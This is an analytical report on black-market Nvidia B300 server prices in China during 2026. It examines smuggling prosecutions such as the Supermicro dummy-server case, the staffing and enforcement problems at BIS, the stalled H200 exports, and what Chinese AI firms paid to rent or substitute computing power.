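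Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Some news reports describe the charges as covering that entire sum. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, for example, wrote that, according to the Department of Justice, the men were charged with helping to smuggle "at least $2.5 billion" of technology. The department's own release gives a figure for diverted goods only between late April and mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China. The prosecutors do not explain the rush, but buyers may have feared that the route would soon close. Washington had recently cut off the H20, Nvidia's lawful chip for China, and the AI Diffusion Rule was due to tighten controls on 15 May.

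An FBI official said in the same release that the men had diverted "hundreds of servers", but that figure looks too low. $510 million would buy roughly 1,000 to 1,800 servers at $280,000 to $500,000 each.

#### The dummy servers

Supermicro's compliance team wanted to see the machines that Company-1 had supposedly installed or stored. Prosecutors say the defendants responded by setting out thousands of non-working copies of Supermicro servers in rented warehouses. The real servers had already left for China. Supermicro carried out one such audit in August 2025.

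Some of the same dummies were allegedly used again when the Commerce Department came to inspect. In December 2025, before the inspection, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and moved them onto the dummies and their boxes, according to the indictment as summarised in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Surveillance cameras filmed them doing this. Sun also allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection.

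#### The charges and where they stand

Prosecutors charged each man with three conspiracies: to violate the Export Control Reform Act, to smuggle goods out of the country and to defraud the United States. Officers arrested Liaw and Sun. Scannell reported for CNN that a court had released Liaw on bail, Sun was in custody awaiting a hearing and Chang was still at large.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to the three original charges and a fourth, conspiracy to obstruct justice. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Liaw's trial was due to begin in November 2026, but the court postponed it until March 2027 when his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro, which could bear on his defence. The only account of this delay comes from Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei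 Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, on a small business news site. Patel also speculates that Sun could testify for the prosecution.

Sun's plea is strong evidence that a conspiracy existed. It does not prove that Liaw took part, which a jury must still decide, or that all $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China.

Supermicro is not a defendant. It said that it had cooperated with investigators and that the case had not affected its operations. It ended its contract with Sun and cut ties with the other two. The indictment largely supports its position, since prosecutors present its compliance team as a target of the deception. Its shares still fell about 12% in after-hours trading on the day of the arrests and were down 20% on the Friday, according to *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026). Fortune (2026) noted a few days later that the company had violated export rules before.

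### Cases in Asia and later US arrests

The alleged Supermicro route ran through Taiwan, where prosecutors brought their own charges. In August 2026 they indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), which quotes the technology site Ars Technica, says the nine are accused of helping to forge documents to cover up illegal exports of AI servers to China. Singapore's cases have also focused on false paperwork and fraud, and Malaysia has opened an inquiry into Megaspeed's local unit.

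The FBI's next large case in the United States involved a much smaller business than Supermicro. On 1 October 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, a server dealer near Los Angeles. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), prosecutors accuse him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China. An FBI official went further, saying Lui had sold the technology to the Chinese government.

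*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that the indictment accuses Lui and others of buying restricted servers in 2023 and 2024, naming permissible buyers and destinations in the paperwork, and sending the machines through Malaysia and Singapore. Two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. Shipping companies don't usually pay for the goods they carry, so the payments could have alerted a bank. One order was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. Lui faces charges of conspiring to violate export law, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money.

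The alleged sales had ended about two years before the arrest. Hsu pleaded guilty five months after his last shipments, and the Supermicro indictment came ten months after the busiest period that prosecutors describe. A rise in arrests in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how much smuggling took place that year, because it mostly reflects what investigators had learned about 2024 and 2025. Smugglers could still conclude from it that they might be arrested years after a deal they had thought was safely finished.

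### Penalties, inspections and vetting

The Export Control Reform Act is the main US law behind these cases. BIS can investigate violations and impose administrative penalties, but only the Department of Justice can bring criminal charges. Conspiring to violate the act carries up to 20 years in prison. The smuggling and fraud conspiracies in the Supermicro case carry up to five years each, so Liaw could in theory face 30 years. Judges often impose far less than the maximum, and how much a potential sentence deters smugglers also depends on their chance of getting caught.

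BIS relies on end-use checks to catch diversion after a sale. An official visits the declared buyer to see whether the goods are there. The Supermicro allegations show how such a check can fail, because an inspector who only compares the serial numbers on boxes with a list of sales would accept a dummy with the right sticker. Trying to switch the server on would expose the dummy, but a warehouse may not have a suitable power supply for a machine that draws 14.5 kilowatts. Even a successful check only proves where the server was on that day.

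To detect diversion, Nvidia asks large buyers for company records and inspects some installations. Choudhury reports that in March 2026 a spokesperson told Al Jazeera that strict compliance was a priority and that the company worked with customers and the government on compliance programmes. But Nvidia usually sells to server makers rather than to final users, and according to Patel it has repeatedly said that it cannot see where hardware goes once it leaves authorised channels. The Taiwanese case raises further doubt about vetting, which cannot work if the company's own staff help to evade it. Nvidia has more control over what happens after the sale.

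Because of Nvidia's refusal to repair or support diverted machines, buyers in China have to pay for repairs and replacements themselves. At the April 2026 price, a single failed GPU represents $128,000 of hardware. Asking Nvidia for help is also risky, since investigators could use the serial number to trace the company that first bought the machine. Local repair shops and spare parts make the lack of support less of a problem. Nvidia had the same incentive to refuse service before the crackdown, so the policy can help explain why smuggled servers are less attractive than lawful ones, but not why their price jumped in the spring.

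### The capacity of BIS

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a small staff for this work. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July 2026 that the enforcement unit had 299 positions, including 25 overseas. Those positions cover all controlled exports to every country, not just AI chips. Kessler (2026) said his staff had more cases and leads than they could handle and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Under President Biden, a BIS official had counted about 150 enforcement agents and 40 analysts, when the United States made more than 32 million exports a year of goods with both civilian and military uses.

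The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for about $158 million for enforcement in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), up from $55 million in fiscal 2024. Kessler put the actual figure for 2026 at $122 million and asked for $301 million for 2027, which would fund 669 positions, 65 of them overseas. The plan includes 290 more agents, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, told Congress on 23 April 2026 that fines would cover the cost of new agents, as Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports. The 2027 request was for the following year's budget, so it cannot have added any agents in time for the spring crackdown.

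Lutnick later faced accusations that he had weakened the same unit. *The Atlantic* reported on 24 November 2026, citing five people familiar with the matter, that he had moved some BIS agents to his personal security detail after members of his existing team resigned. The agents were to travel on his private aircraft and guard his homes. The Commerce Department cited credible threats against him and confirmed that some agents had temporarily taken on protective duties, according to International Business Times' *Lutnick Pulled Agents From US AI Chip Security* (2026). How much this hurt enforcement depends on how many agents moved and for how long.

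In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), published on 3 December, former officials make a second, more serious accusation, alleging that Lutnick and his deputies interfered with investigations. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes the central claim, that dozens of inquiries into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025. Frustrated investigators began taking cases to the FBI. This account relies on insiders who may have their own quarrels with Lutnick, but it would help explain why the FBI became so prominent in the 2026 cases. BIS was still involved, and the Department of Justice credits both it and the FBI with investigating the Supermicro case.

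BIS also made little use of its trade blacklist, the Entity List. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Lutnick and Kessler in July that BIS had added nobody to the list since 9 October 2025. It had added 465 entries in 2023. She also cited a Reuters report that the government had held back from listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks. Warren is a political opponent of the administration, and her letter is not entirely consistent, since one of her questions mentions four additions in 2026. But on either count, the list hardly changed while prosecutors were bringing the Supermicro case. BIS became more active in November, when it listed Megaspeed. International Business Times also reported the blacklisting of an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, which Alibaba said it would fight in court.

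### Why one prosecution could frighten the trade

An agency with so few inspectors could not have searched every shipment, so the crackdown had to work largely through fear. Hsu had to deceive his suppliers, and other traders could blame his arrest on his own carelessness. The Supermicro case was better suited to frightening them because Liaw was a director of a company that built the servers. According to the prosecutors, he and Chang helped get Company-1's orders past Supermicro's internal controls. Intermediaries who had relied on similar help at any manufacturer now had to consider that their contact might be under investigation or might stop taking the risk.

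Honest employees also had reason to change their behaviour. After reading about the dummy servers, a compliance officer at another manufacturer would know that a room full of labelled boxes might not contain working servers. The officer could insist on seeing the machines run, or advise against selling to a new company in Southeast Asia. Either would reduce the supply available to smugglers without further arrests.

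The indictment also gave people outside Supermicro reason to worry. Prosecutors describe what the defendants discussed on encrypted messaging apps, including quantities, delivery addresses in China and ways to avoid detection. Investigators must therefore have obtained some of the messages or spoken to someone who had seen them. The Department of Justice did not name Company-1, its executives or the broker who helped Sun with the stickers. People who had done business with them could not tell whether their own messages were among the evidence.

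Banks, insurers and freight companies earn a small fee on each deal, but an investigation could cost them far more. A bank can refuse a payment without knowing that it is illegal, simply because a two-year-old company spending tens of millions of dollars on servers is not worth the trouble. A smuggler needs a seller, a source of finance and a carrier, so one refusal can stop a sale that everybody else still wants.

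Lawful buyers reacted similarly to a later scandal. In November 2026 Nvidia's board said it would investigate the relationship between its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an executive who had worked for Megaspeed. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of a firm that installs Nvidia systems, who said that a "very conservative" customer had held back a purchase in case the investigation ended badly. That customer had apparently done nothing wrong, and buyers with something to hide would have stronger reasons to wait.

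The only direct evidence so far that the Liaw case frightened smugglers comes from four people who told Pan and colleagues that scarcity followed it. Company-1's purchases all date from 2024 and 2025, so its route may already have closed before the arrests. The indictment names the H100, H200 and B200 but not the B300. If the case reduced the supply of B300 servers in the spring, it probably did so by discouraging other sellers. It did not discourage all of them, since the broker who spoke to *Caijing* brought in another B300 server in April.

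## How far does the crackdown explain the price rise?

The crackdown probably caused much of the rise in B300 prices after March 2026, but the public evidence is too limited to show how much. Prices were already climbing before prosecutors charged Liaw. Chinese demand for computing was growing very fast in the same months, and the lawful H200 chips that Chinese firms had expected did not arrive. These causes strengthen each other, because growing demand raises prices most when sellers cannot bring in more goods.

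### The risk premium

Most research on how enforcement affects black-market prices concerns illegal drugs. Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman set out the basic theory in *Risks and Prices* (1986). Smugglers and dealers want to make money, so they charge customers for the expenses and risks that enforcement creates. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) compares this with the pay of deep-sea divers, who earn more than construction workers doing similar work on land because their job is riskier. The risk premium is the part of a black-market price that compensates sellers for the chance of seizure, loss or prosecution.

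Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, turn the theory into a formula. Suppose a seller spends C to buy and ship a server and loses it with probability p, in which case he also suffers a penalty worth F. He spends C whatever happens but receives the price P only if the server arrives. On average he breaks even when (1 − p)P = C + pF, which gives:

P = (C + pF) / (1 − p)

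The formula assumes that sellers are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average result, and that competition leaves them no profit after costs. C includes what the seller spends on avoiding detection. Becker and colleagues include in this the inefficient methods that smugglers have to use and the disadvantage of being unable to enforce contracts in court.

In the simplest case, the seller fears losing the server but no further penalty, so F is zero. If C is the US price, the late-2025 prices imply a chance of loss of about 15%, and the April prices imply about 46%. In late 2025, a smuggler who bought 100 servers for $50 million would have roughly broken even after losing 15 and selling the rest for $586,000 each. In April, 100 servers cost $55 million, and a smuggler could have lost 46 and still broken even by selling the rest for $1,025,000 each.

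These percentages are illustrations, and the April one is sensitive to the assumptions. It would fall to 37% if brokers, freight and false paperwork added $100,000 to the cost of each server, or to 23% if there were no such extra costs but the seller also feared a penalty worth $1 million per server. A lower US price would raise it. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report, gives a US price of nearly $400,000, which would imply a 61% chance of loss. Margins also differ between deals, and the two that Epoch AI recorded, with markups of 28% and 106%, would imply chances of 22% and 51%.

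In late 2025, the whole margin was about $86,000 per server, and it was shared among everyone along the smuggling route. Little can have been left to compensate them for risk, so smugglers must have thought they were fairly safe.

#### Scarcity profit

Part of the April margin was probably profit from scarcity rather than a premium for risk. High margins attract new sellers, and over a year or two their competition pushes the price back towards cost plus a premium for risk. A few weeks is too short for that, so anyone who still has a server can charge whatever buyers will pay. If half of the April margin was scarcity profit, the implied chance of loss falls from 46% to 30%.

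The known seizures also suggest that 46% is too high. US officials reported seizing more than $50 million in hardware and cash in Operation Gatekeeper, while at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in a single quarter of 2025. Smugglers can also lose money if a supplier cancels an order or a carrier abandons a shipment in Malaysia. But a smuggler who expected to lose one server in 20 would need the April price only if he valued the penalty at about $8.5 million per server. A large smuggler can spread the penalty of a long prison sentence over hundreds of servers. Either sellers feared far greater losses than the known seizures would justify, or they were making large profits from scarcity.

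Becker and colleagues point out that tougher penalties increase the profits of sellers who escape them. The market price has to compensate sellers for the average risk, including the losses of those who are caught, so a seller who is not caught gets the higher price without the loss. Whoever owned the B300 server that *Caijing*'s broker brought to China in April would have gained from Liaw's arrest in this way.

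### What drug markets suggest

Research on drugs gives some reason to doubt that one prosecution could push up a price by 75%. In *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, Pollack and Reuter (2014) find that prohibition itself makes drugs much more expensive, but they find little evidence that raising the risk of arrest or seizure pushes prices up further. Caulkins and Reuter think an American cocaine seller's risk of prison was plausibly more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, yet the price of cocaine fell by three-quarters over the same period.

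Enforcement should be more effective against the server trade than against the cocaine trade. Drugs gain most of their value after they enter the country. In Caulkins and Reuter's example, a kilogram of heroin costs $50,000 at the US border and $500,000 on the street. If riskier smuggling raises the border price by half, the street price rises by only about 5%, provided that later dealers pass on just the extra dollars. This is why Reuter and Kleiman expected pressure on importers to have modest effects on retail prices. A B300 server enters China as a finished machine and passes through few hands afterwards, so the final buyer pays nearly all of any increase in smuggling costs.

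The smuggled chip market also has far fewer sellers than the cocaine market. Roughly a million Americans sell cocaine at retail each year, and even a big police operation arrests only a few hundred. Epoch AI assumed that between 20 and 200 vendors sold smuggled chips in China in 2025, and two alleged networks account for almost 90% of the chips in publicly known cases. Caulkins and Reuter expect arrests, or the threat of them, to work better in small markets. They cite an account that LSD became scarce in the United States around 2001 because the authorities had imprisoned a few key producers.

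The effect of a crackdown also depends on how much enforcement came before it. Caulkins and Reuter conclude that modest enforcement produces most of prohibition's effect on prices and that extra effort adds little. In their breakdown of the retail price of cocaine in 1990, 24% compensated sellers for the risk of prison and only 1% was the wholesale price in Colombia. For a B300 server in late 2025, the normal US price made up 85% of the black-market price. Illegality added so little that the trade had perhaps not yet faced even modest enforcement, so the first serious effort could have had a large effect.

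Drug prices sometimes jump suddenly. Figures collected by Caulkins and Reuter show that the US price of methamphetamine rose 59% between 1994 and 1995, and that the price of heroin in Australia tripled between 2000 and 2001. They suggest that the authorities can cause such a shock by removing a large share of suppliers at once or by closing off a method on which all suppliers rely. The Supermicro case could have done some of both, because it exposed an alleged route that had handled up to $2.5 billion worth of servers and alerted inspectors to the use of dummy machines. But researchers still disagree about whether police action caused the Australian heroin shortage, even though they had far better price data than anyone has for servers. In most of the cases that Caulkins and Reuter review, prices returned to normal within a year or two as suppliers adapted.

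### Why the price does not reveal the quantity

The price rise alone does not show whether fewer servers reached China, or how many fewer. That depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one per cent. If the elasticity is constant and nothing else changes, sales after a 75% price rise equal the old sales divided by 1.75 to the power of the elasticity. The last column of the table assumes that buyers also want 1.75 times as many servers as before at any price.

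| Elasticity | Servers sold, demand unchanged | Total spending, demand unchanged | Servers sold, demand up 1.75-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% fewer | 32% more | 32% more |
| 1 | 43% fewer | No change | No change |
| 2 | 67% fewer | 43% less | 43% fewer |

The same price rise is therefore consistent with the trade having shrunk by two-thirds or grown by a third. If the elasticity is 1 and demand has grown 1.75-fold, smugglers are delivering the same number of servers as before and charging 75% more for each.

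Becker and colleagues put the elasticity of demand for drugs at about one-half, but the elasticity for B300 servers is unknown. An AI company has more alternatives than an addict, since it can rent GPUs abroad or make do with older chips, which suggests that its demand is more elastic. But switching takes time, and for a few weeks a firm that has promised a service to customers may pay almost any price. The elasticity was therefore probably lower in April than it would be over a full year.

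When the elasticity is below 1, enforcement reduces the number of servers sold but increases buyers' total spending. Becker and colleagues regard this as a paradox of prohibition, because the extra money pays for more smuggling effort. In the first row of the table, smugglers deliver 24% fewer servers but take in 32% more revenue, which they can use to hire brokers, set up front companies and find new routes.

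### Chinese demand for computing

There is good evidence that demand was growing. Pan and colleagues cite a note in which the investment bank Morgan Stanley reported that Chinese models' share of the tokens AI models process worldwide rose from 5% in March 2025 to 32% in March 2026. They say the share "nearly tripled", but a rise from 5% to 32% is more than sixfold, so either the description or one of the percentages must be wrong. Morgan Stanley attributed the growth to improvements in coding and in agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks.

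The growth at individual companies is more useful for explaining prices because it covers roughly the period when the black-market price began to climb. MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen each reported that token use in February and March 2026 was up to six or seven times higher than in December. Token use had already grown by February, before the Supermicro indictment on 19 March.

Demand for tokens does not translate directly into demand for servers in China. A company with idle machines can serve more customers without buying anything, and better software produces more tokens from the same hardware. Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download, so some of the tokens in Morgan Stanley's worldwide figure may come from data centres outside China. Still, at an elasticity of 1 and with no fall in supply, a 75% rise in demand for B300 servers would explain the whole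 price rise, and that is much smaller than the sixfold increase in token use.

But rising demand does not raise a price if sellers can easily bring in more goods. In the basic model of Becker and colleagues, every unit costs the same to supply, so extra demand brings more goods to market at an unchanged price. The server trade seems to have worked roughly like this in 2025, when Chinese firms also wanted many chips but a B300 cost only about 17% more in China than in the United States. Something must have prevented smugglers from keeping up in 2026, and the crackdown is an obvious candidate. Alternatively, demand may have grown faster than anyone could organise shipments, or brokers abroad may have been unable to get enough B300 servers from manufacturers.

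GPU rents in China also rose. They had been lower than US rents, apparently because smuggled chips were so plentiful, but the *Financial Times* survey that Tom's Hardware describes found that they had reached or passed US levels. A customer who rents a GPU in a Chinese data centre does not take on the risk of smuggling it, so the higher rents show that computing power in general had become scarce in China. They do not show whether supply had fallen or demand had grown.

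Demand stayed strong later in the year. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker and comply with the US rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). These orders came too late to affect the April price, but they make it hard to believe that the surge in token use was just a fad.

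### The stalled H200

Chinese firms had expected to get much of their computing power lawfully in 2026. Reuters cited a *Financial Times* report in January that Nvidia expected orders for more than 1 million H200 chips from Chinese customers, and that its suppliers had been working around the clock to start shipping as early as March. An H200 has the same peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so a million H200s would be a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents.

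#### The US conditions

The US rule that took effect on 15 January made these sales possible but difficult. It covers chips below set limits on processing performance and on how fast the chip can read its memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires exporters to certify that a sale will not delay US customers' orders for advanced chips or use factory capacity that American buyers need. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to users in the United States. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment on US soil.

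TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must go to the United States for testing before they can go to China. When they enter the United States, they incur a 25% tariff, which President Trump imposed on the day the rule was published. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the government uses this tariff to collect its promised share of the revenue. Exporters cannot avoid it by sending the chips directly from Taiwan, because shipments to China from any third country still face a presumption of denial. Cloud companies must also promise not to pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission from BIS, which is awkward in China because leading developers there publish their models.

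#### China's import block

China stopped the trade before these conditions could be tested. According to Reuters, customs officials told import agents in January that the H200 could not enter the country, and other officials warned technology companies not to buy it unless necessary. Nvidia's suppliers then paused production of parts. China wanted to reduce its dependence on American technology and support its own chipmakers.

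The US government nevertheless kept approving customers. By mid-May it had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, but The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reports that none had arrived. The Standard later reported a limit of 100,000 each. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

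Larger deliveries began in the summer. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips by August, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. Chinese regulators wanted the firms to keep the chips in Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border. By November, two people familiar with the matter had told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, while China had let only small numbers into the mainland. AsiaOne's copy of the story also cites a July report that China might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in all, and that it wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference.

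Nvidia has since stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, confirmed this on 17 November and said the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the quarter to 25 October. She gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The $2.4 billion is hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 chips, since each chip would have cost only $4,000. At a more realistic $30,000 each, it would buy 80,000. Kessler's testimony makes large licensed exports before that quarter unlikely. Either the figure of 600,000 is far too high, or most of the chips in Hong Kong came from sales that Nvidia did not count as licensed sales to China.

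#### The effect on the B300 price

When Pan and colleagues published their report in April, no H200s had been shipped to China under the new policy. Their sources said that uncertainty about these exports had helped push up the price of the B300. This fits the timing, since China blocked the H200 in January and B300 prices started climbing early in the year. A company that had planned to buy H200s might well have turned to the black market when it learned they were not coming.

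However, Chinese firms could not lawfully buy the H200 in late 2025 either, so the block did not make chips scarcer than before. It could raise the B300 price above its late-2025 level only if the prospect of H200s had been holding that price down. This is possible if the 4 million yuan quote dates from after 8 December, when Trump said he would allow the sales, because buyers then had a reason to wait. If the quote is from October or November, the block mostly restored the market conditions in which it was made.

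Smugglers may also have reacted to Trump's announcement. The return of lawful H20 sales had apparently weakened black-market demand in July 2025, so distributors in December had reason to fear being left with expensive stock. If they ordered fewer servers that month, fewer would have arrived in early 2026, just as demand was rising sharply. In that case, relaxing export controls would have caused a shortage even without the crackdown.

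### Server and memory prices worldwide

Worldwide costs explain only a small part of the April price. They account for 11% of the increase in China if smugglers passed on exactly the $50,000 increase in the US price, and 13% if smugglers kept the same percentage markup.

The cost of memory chips was the main pressure on server prices later in the year. Ford and King (2026) reported in *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* that server makers had told large customers by August to expect increases of more than 15% in many cases because of soaring memory costs. The increases apply to systems shipped from early 2027, so they cannot have contributed directly to the April price.

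The memory shortage could also have made Chinese buyers more willing to pay a high price for a B300 by making other AI servers more expensive. The US server price does not reflect this effect. One trader told the *Financial Times* that rising component costs had made it harder to move away from Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware. The effect would be strongest in China, where many buyers were looking for alternatives, but no figures show how large it was.

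### Testing the explanation

The strongest evidence that the crackdown raised prices is the timing. Pan and colleagues' sources said the sharp part of the rise came after the Liaw prosecution. The other known causes did not change so abruptly. Token use had been growing for months, the H200 had been held up since January, and server prices rose slowly worldwide.

A sudden acceleration can have other explanations, though. Distributors can meet growing demand from stock for a while with little change in price. Once the stock runs out, the price can jump without any new event. Buyers who fear a shortage may also order early, which brings the shortage on sooner. In that case the crackdown would still have contributed, but by increasing demand as well as reducing supply.

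The sources also give no price for the middle of March, so it is unclear how much of the rise came before the indictment. It would be two-thirds if a B300 server already cost 6 million yuan that day, but only one-third if it cost 5 million. Enforcement may have contributed even to the earlier rise, because the Department of Justice had announced Operation Gatekeeper in December. The same four people supplied both the price and the explanation for it, so the explanation is not independent evidence.

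#### Comparisons with other prices

The US price rose much less, so worldwide causes cannot explain most of the increase in China. But the growth of Chinese AI services and the H200 block are also specific to China, so a comparison with the United States cannot separate their effects from the crackdown's.

The price of a server built around the A100, a GPU that Nvidia launched in 2020, rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000, according to Tom's Hardware. That is a larger percentage rise than for the B300. Many A100 servers must have been in China for years, and sellers who already have them there do not need to smuggle them in, so a higher risk of smuggling cannot directly explain the increase. Buyers must have been competing for a limited stock, either because they needed more computing or because they could no longer get newer chips.

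The A100 prices therefore support the idea that much of the increase across the market was profit from scarcity, but the crackdown may still have caused that scarcity. If smugglers bring in fewer B300 servers, buyers who can't get one turn to whatever else is available, which raises the price of old machines too.

#### How much to attribute to the crackdown

Even perfect data might not yield a single percentage for each cause, because the effects of lower supply and higher demand multiply. Suppose the elasticity is 1, demand grew by 40%, and the crackdown reduced the number of servers sold by 20%. The price would then rise by 75%, since 1.4 divided by 0.8 is 1.75. Without the crackdown it would have risen by 40%, and without the extra demand by 25%. Those two figures add to 65%, and the other ten percentage points arise only because both changes happened at once.

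The evidence suggests that different causes mattered at different times. Growing demand, perhaps together with the H200 block, probably drove most of the slower rise before the indictment. The crackdown is the most likely reason for the sharper rise afterwards, because it made it harder for smugglers to meet demand that was already high. Worldwide costs contributed about a tenth of the price rise. The Reuters headline figure is therefore consistent with either a successful crackdown or a weak one that coincided with a boom in demand.

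### Data that would separate the causes

Prices with exact dates would help most, and public purchasing records may provide them. On 21 October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University published the result of a tender for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). The record is better evidence than an anonymous quote because it gives the supplier and the accepted price, but it does not confirm delivery or show where the cards came from. A series of such tenders from December to April would show whether prices jumped in the weeks after 19 March, after the January customs block, or after neither. Universities are unlikely to advertise for B300 servers, but the prices of older chips would still help to date the shortage.

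The number of servers arriving each month would distinguish a fall in supply from a rise in demand. Arrivals should have dropped in late March and April if the crackdown was the main cause, and held steady or increased if demand was. Isabel Juniewicz's comparison of Chinese and Malaysian customs records covers 2024 and 2025, and a monthly version for 2026 might show a change, at least on the Malaysian route. A drop on that route would not establish that total arrivals fell, however, because smugglers could have moved to another country.

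The fees that brokers and carriers charge to move a server would measure the risk premium more directly than the final price does, because a carrier who fears arrest charges more for the same trip, whatever the buyer is willing to pay. If those fees rose several-fold in April, fear of prosecution was adding to the price. If they barely moved while the price nearly doubled, the owners of the servers were profiting from scarcity. The small fee that *Caijing*'s broker received is weak evidence for profit from scarcity, because he did not know at the time what the servers were worth.

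## What did Chinese AI firms pay, and what did they use instead?

In April 2026, Chinese firms paid up to 190,000 yuan a month to rent a B300 server, or about $4.76 per GPU per hour. Many preferred renting to paying 7 million yuan for a server. Firms that could not get enough B300s used older Nvidia servers, workstation and gaming cards or Huawei's Ascend chips, or rented GPUs in data centres abroad. Most of the substitutes inside China work well enough for inference but are much less suitable for training large models.

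### The cost of a GPU-hour

A month has about 730 hours, so renting eight GPUs for 190,000 yuan a month comes to 32.5 yuan per GPU-hour if the tenant uses them all the time. If the GPUs are idle half the time, each GPU-hour of useful work costs 65 yuan. Pan and colleagues give 190,000 yuan as the highest rent on a one-year contract, so some tenants probably paid less.

The hourly cost of owning a server depends on how long it stays useful. The table shows the purchase price spread over three years and over five years of constant use, excluding power and upkeep.

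| Purchase price | Yuan per GPU-hour over three years | Yuan per GPU-hour over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million yuan (China, late 2025) | 19.0 | 11.4 |
| 7 million yuan (China, April 2026) | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| $550,000 (United States, April 2026) | 17.9 | 10.7 |

An investor who bought a server for 7 million yuan and rented it out for 190,000 yuan a month would recover the price in about 37 months. At the same rent, recovering a price of 4 million yuan would have taken 21 months, although rents were probably lower in late 2025. An American owner who charged the same $4.76 would recover $550,000 in less than 20 months.

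Electricity hardly changes these figures. The server draws 14.5 kilowatts, which at an assumed 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour costs about 6,400 yuan a month, or 3% of the rent. Repairs are a bigger risk, since losing one GPU costs more than four months' rent for the whole server.

Rents outside China were rising too. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) gives figures from an index by Liquid Compute, a New York startup. A B300 rented for $4.55 an hour in November 2025 and $7.19 on 24 November 2026, after a peak of $7.72 in October. If the rise was steady, the rate in April was about $6, more than the Chinese rent. But the Chinese figure is for a one-year contract, and long contracts usually cost less per hour than short ones. Measures of the current rate also differ widely. *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026)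 puts the B300 at $10.85 an hour on 28 November.

### Why many firms preferred to rent

Renting ties up much less money, especially for a firm that needs many GPUs for a short time. Will DePue's highest estimate is that training one of the Chinese models he examined took 3,000 Blackwell GPUs for three months. Buying 375 B300 servers to do this would have cost 2.6 billion yuan ($384 million) in April. Renting them for three months would have cost 214 million yuan ($31 million). A one-year contract would have cost 855 million yuan, but the firm could have used the servers for inference in the remaining nine months.

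Large companies also had a legal reason to rent. When a data-centre operator owns the server, the tenant's accounts show a fee for computing and no restricted hardware, so the tenant doesn't have to explain smuggled goods to an auditor. The tenant still risks US sanctions, particularly if it knows where the server came from.

The operator also has to deal with breakdowns. Nvidia does not repair restricted hardware, and it told the *Financial Times* that building data centres from smuggled products was "a dead end", according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *In China, Nvidia chips are selling at record prices*. An operator with hundreds of servers can keep spare parts and employ its own technicians, but a firm with two servers could lose half its computing power in a single breakdown.

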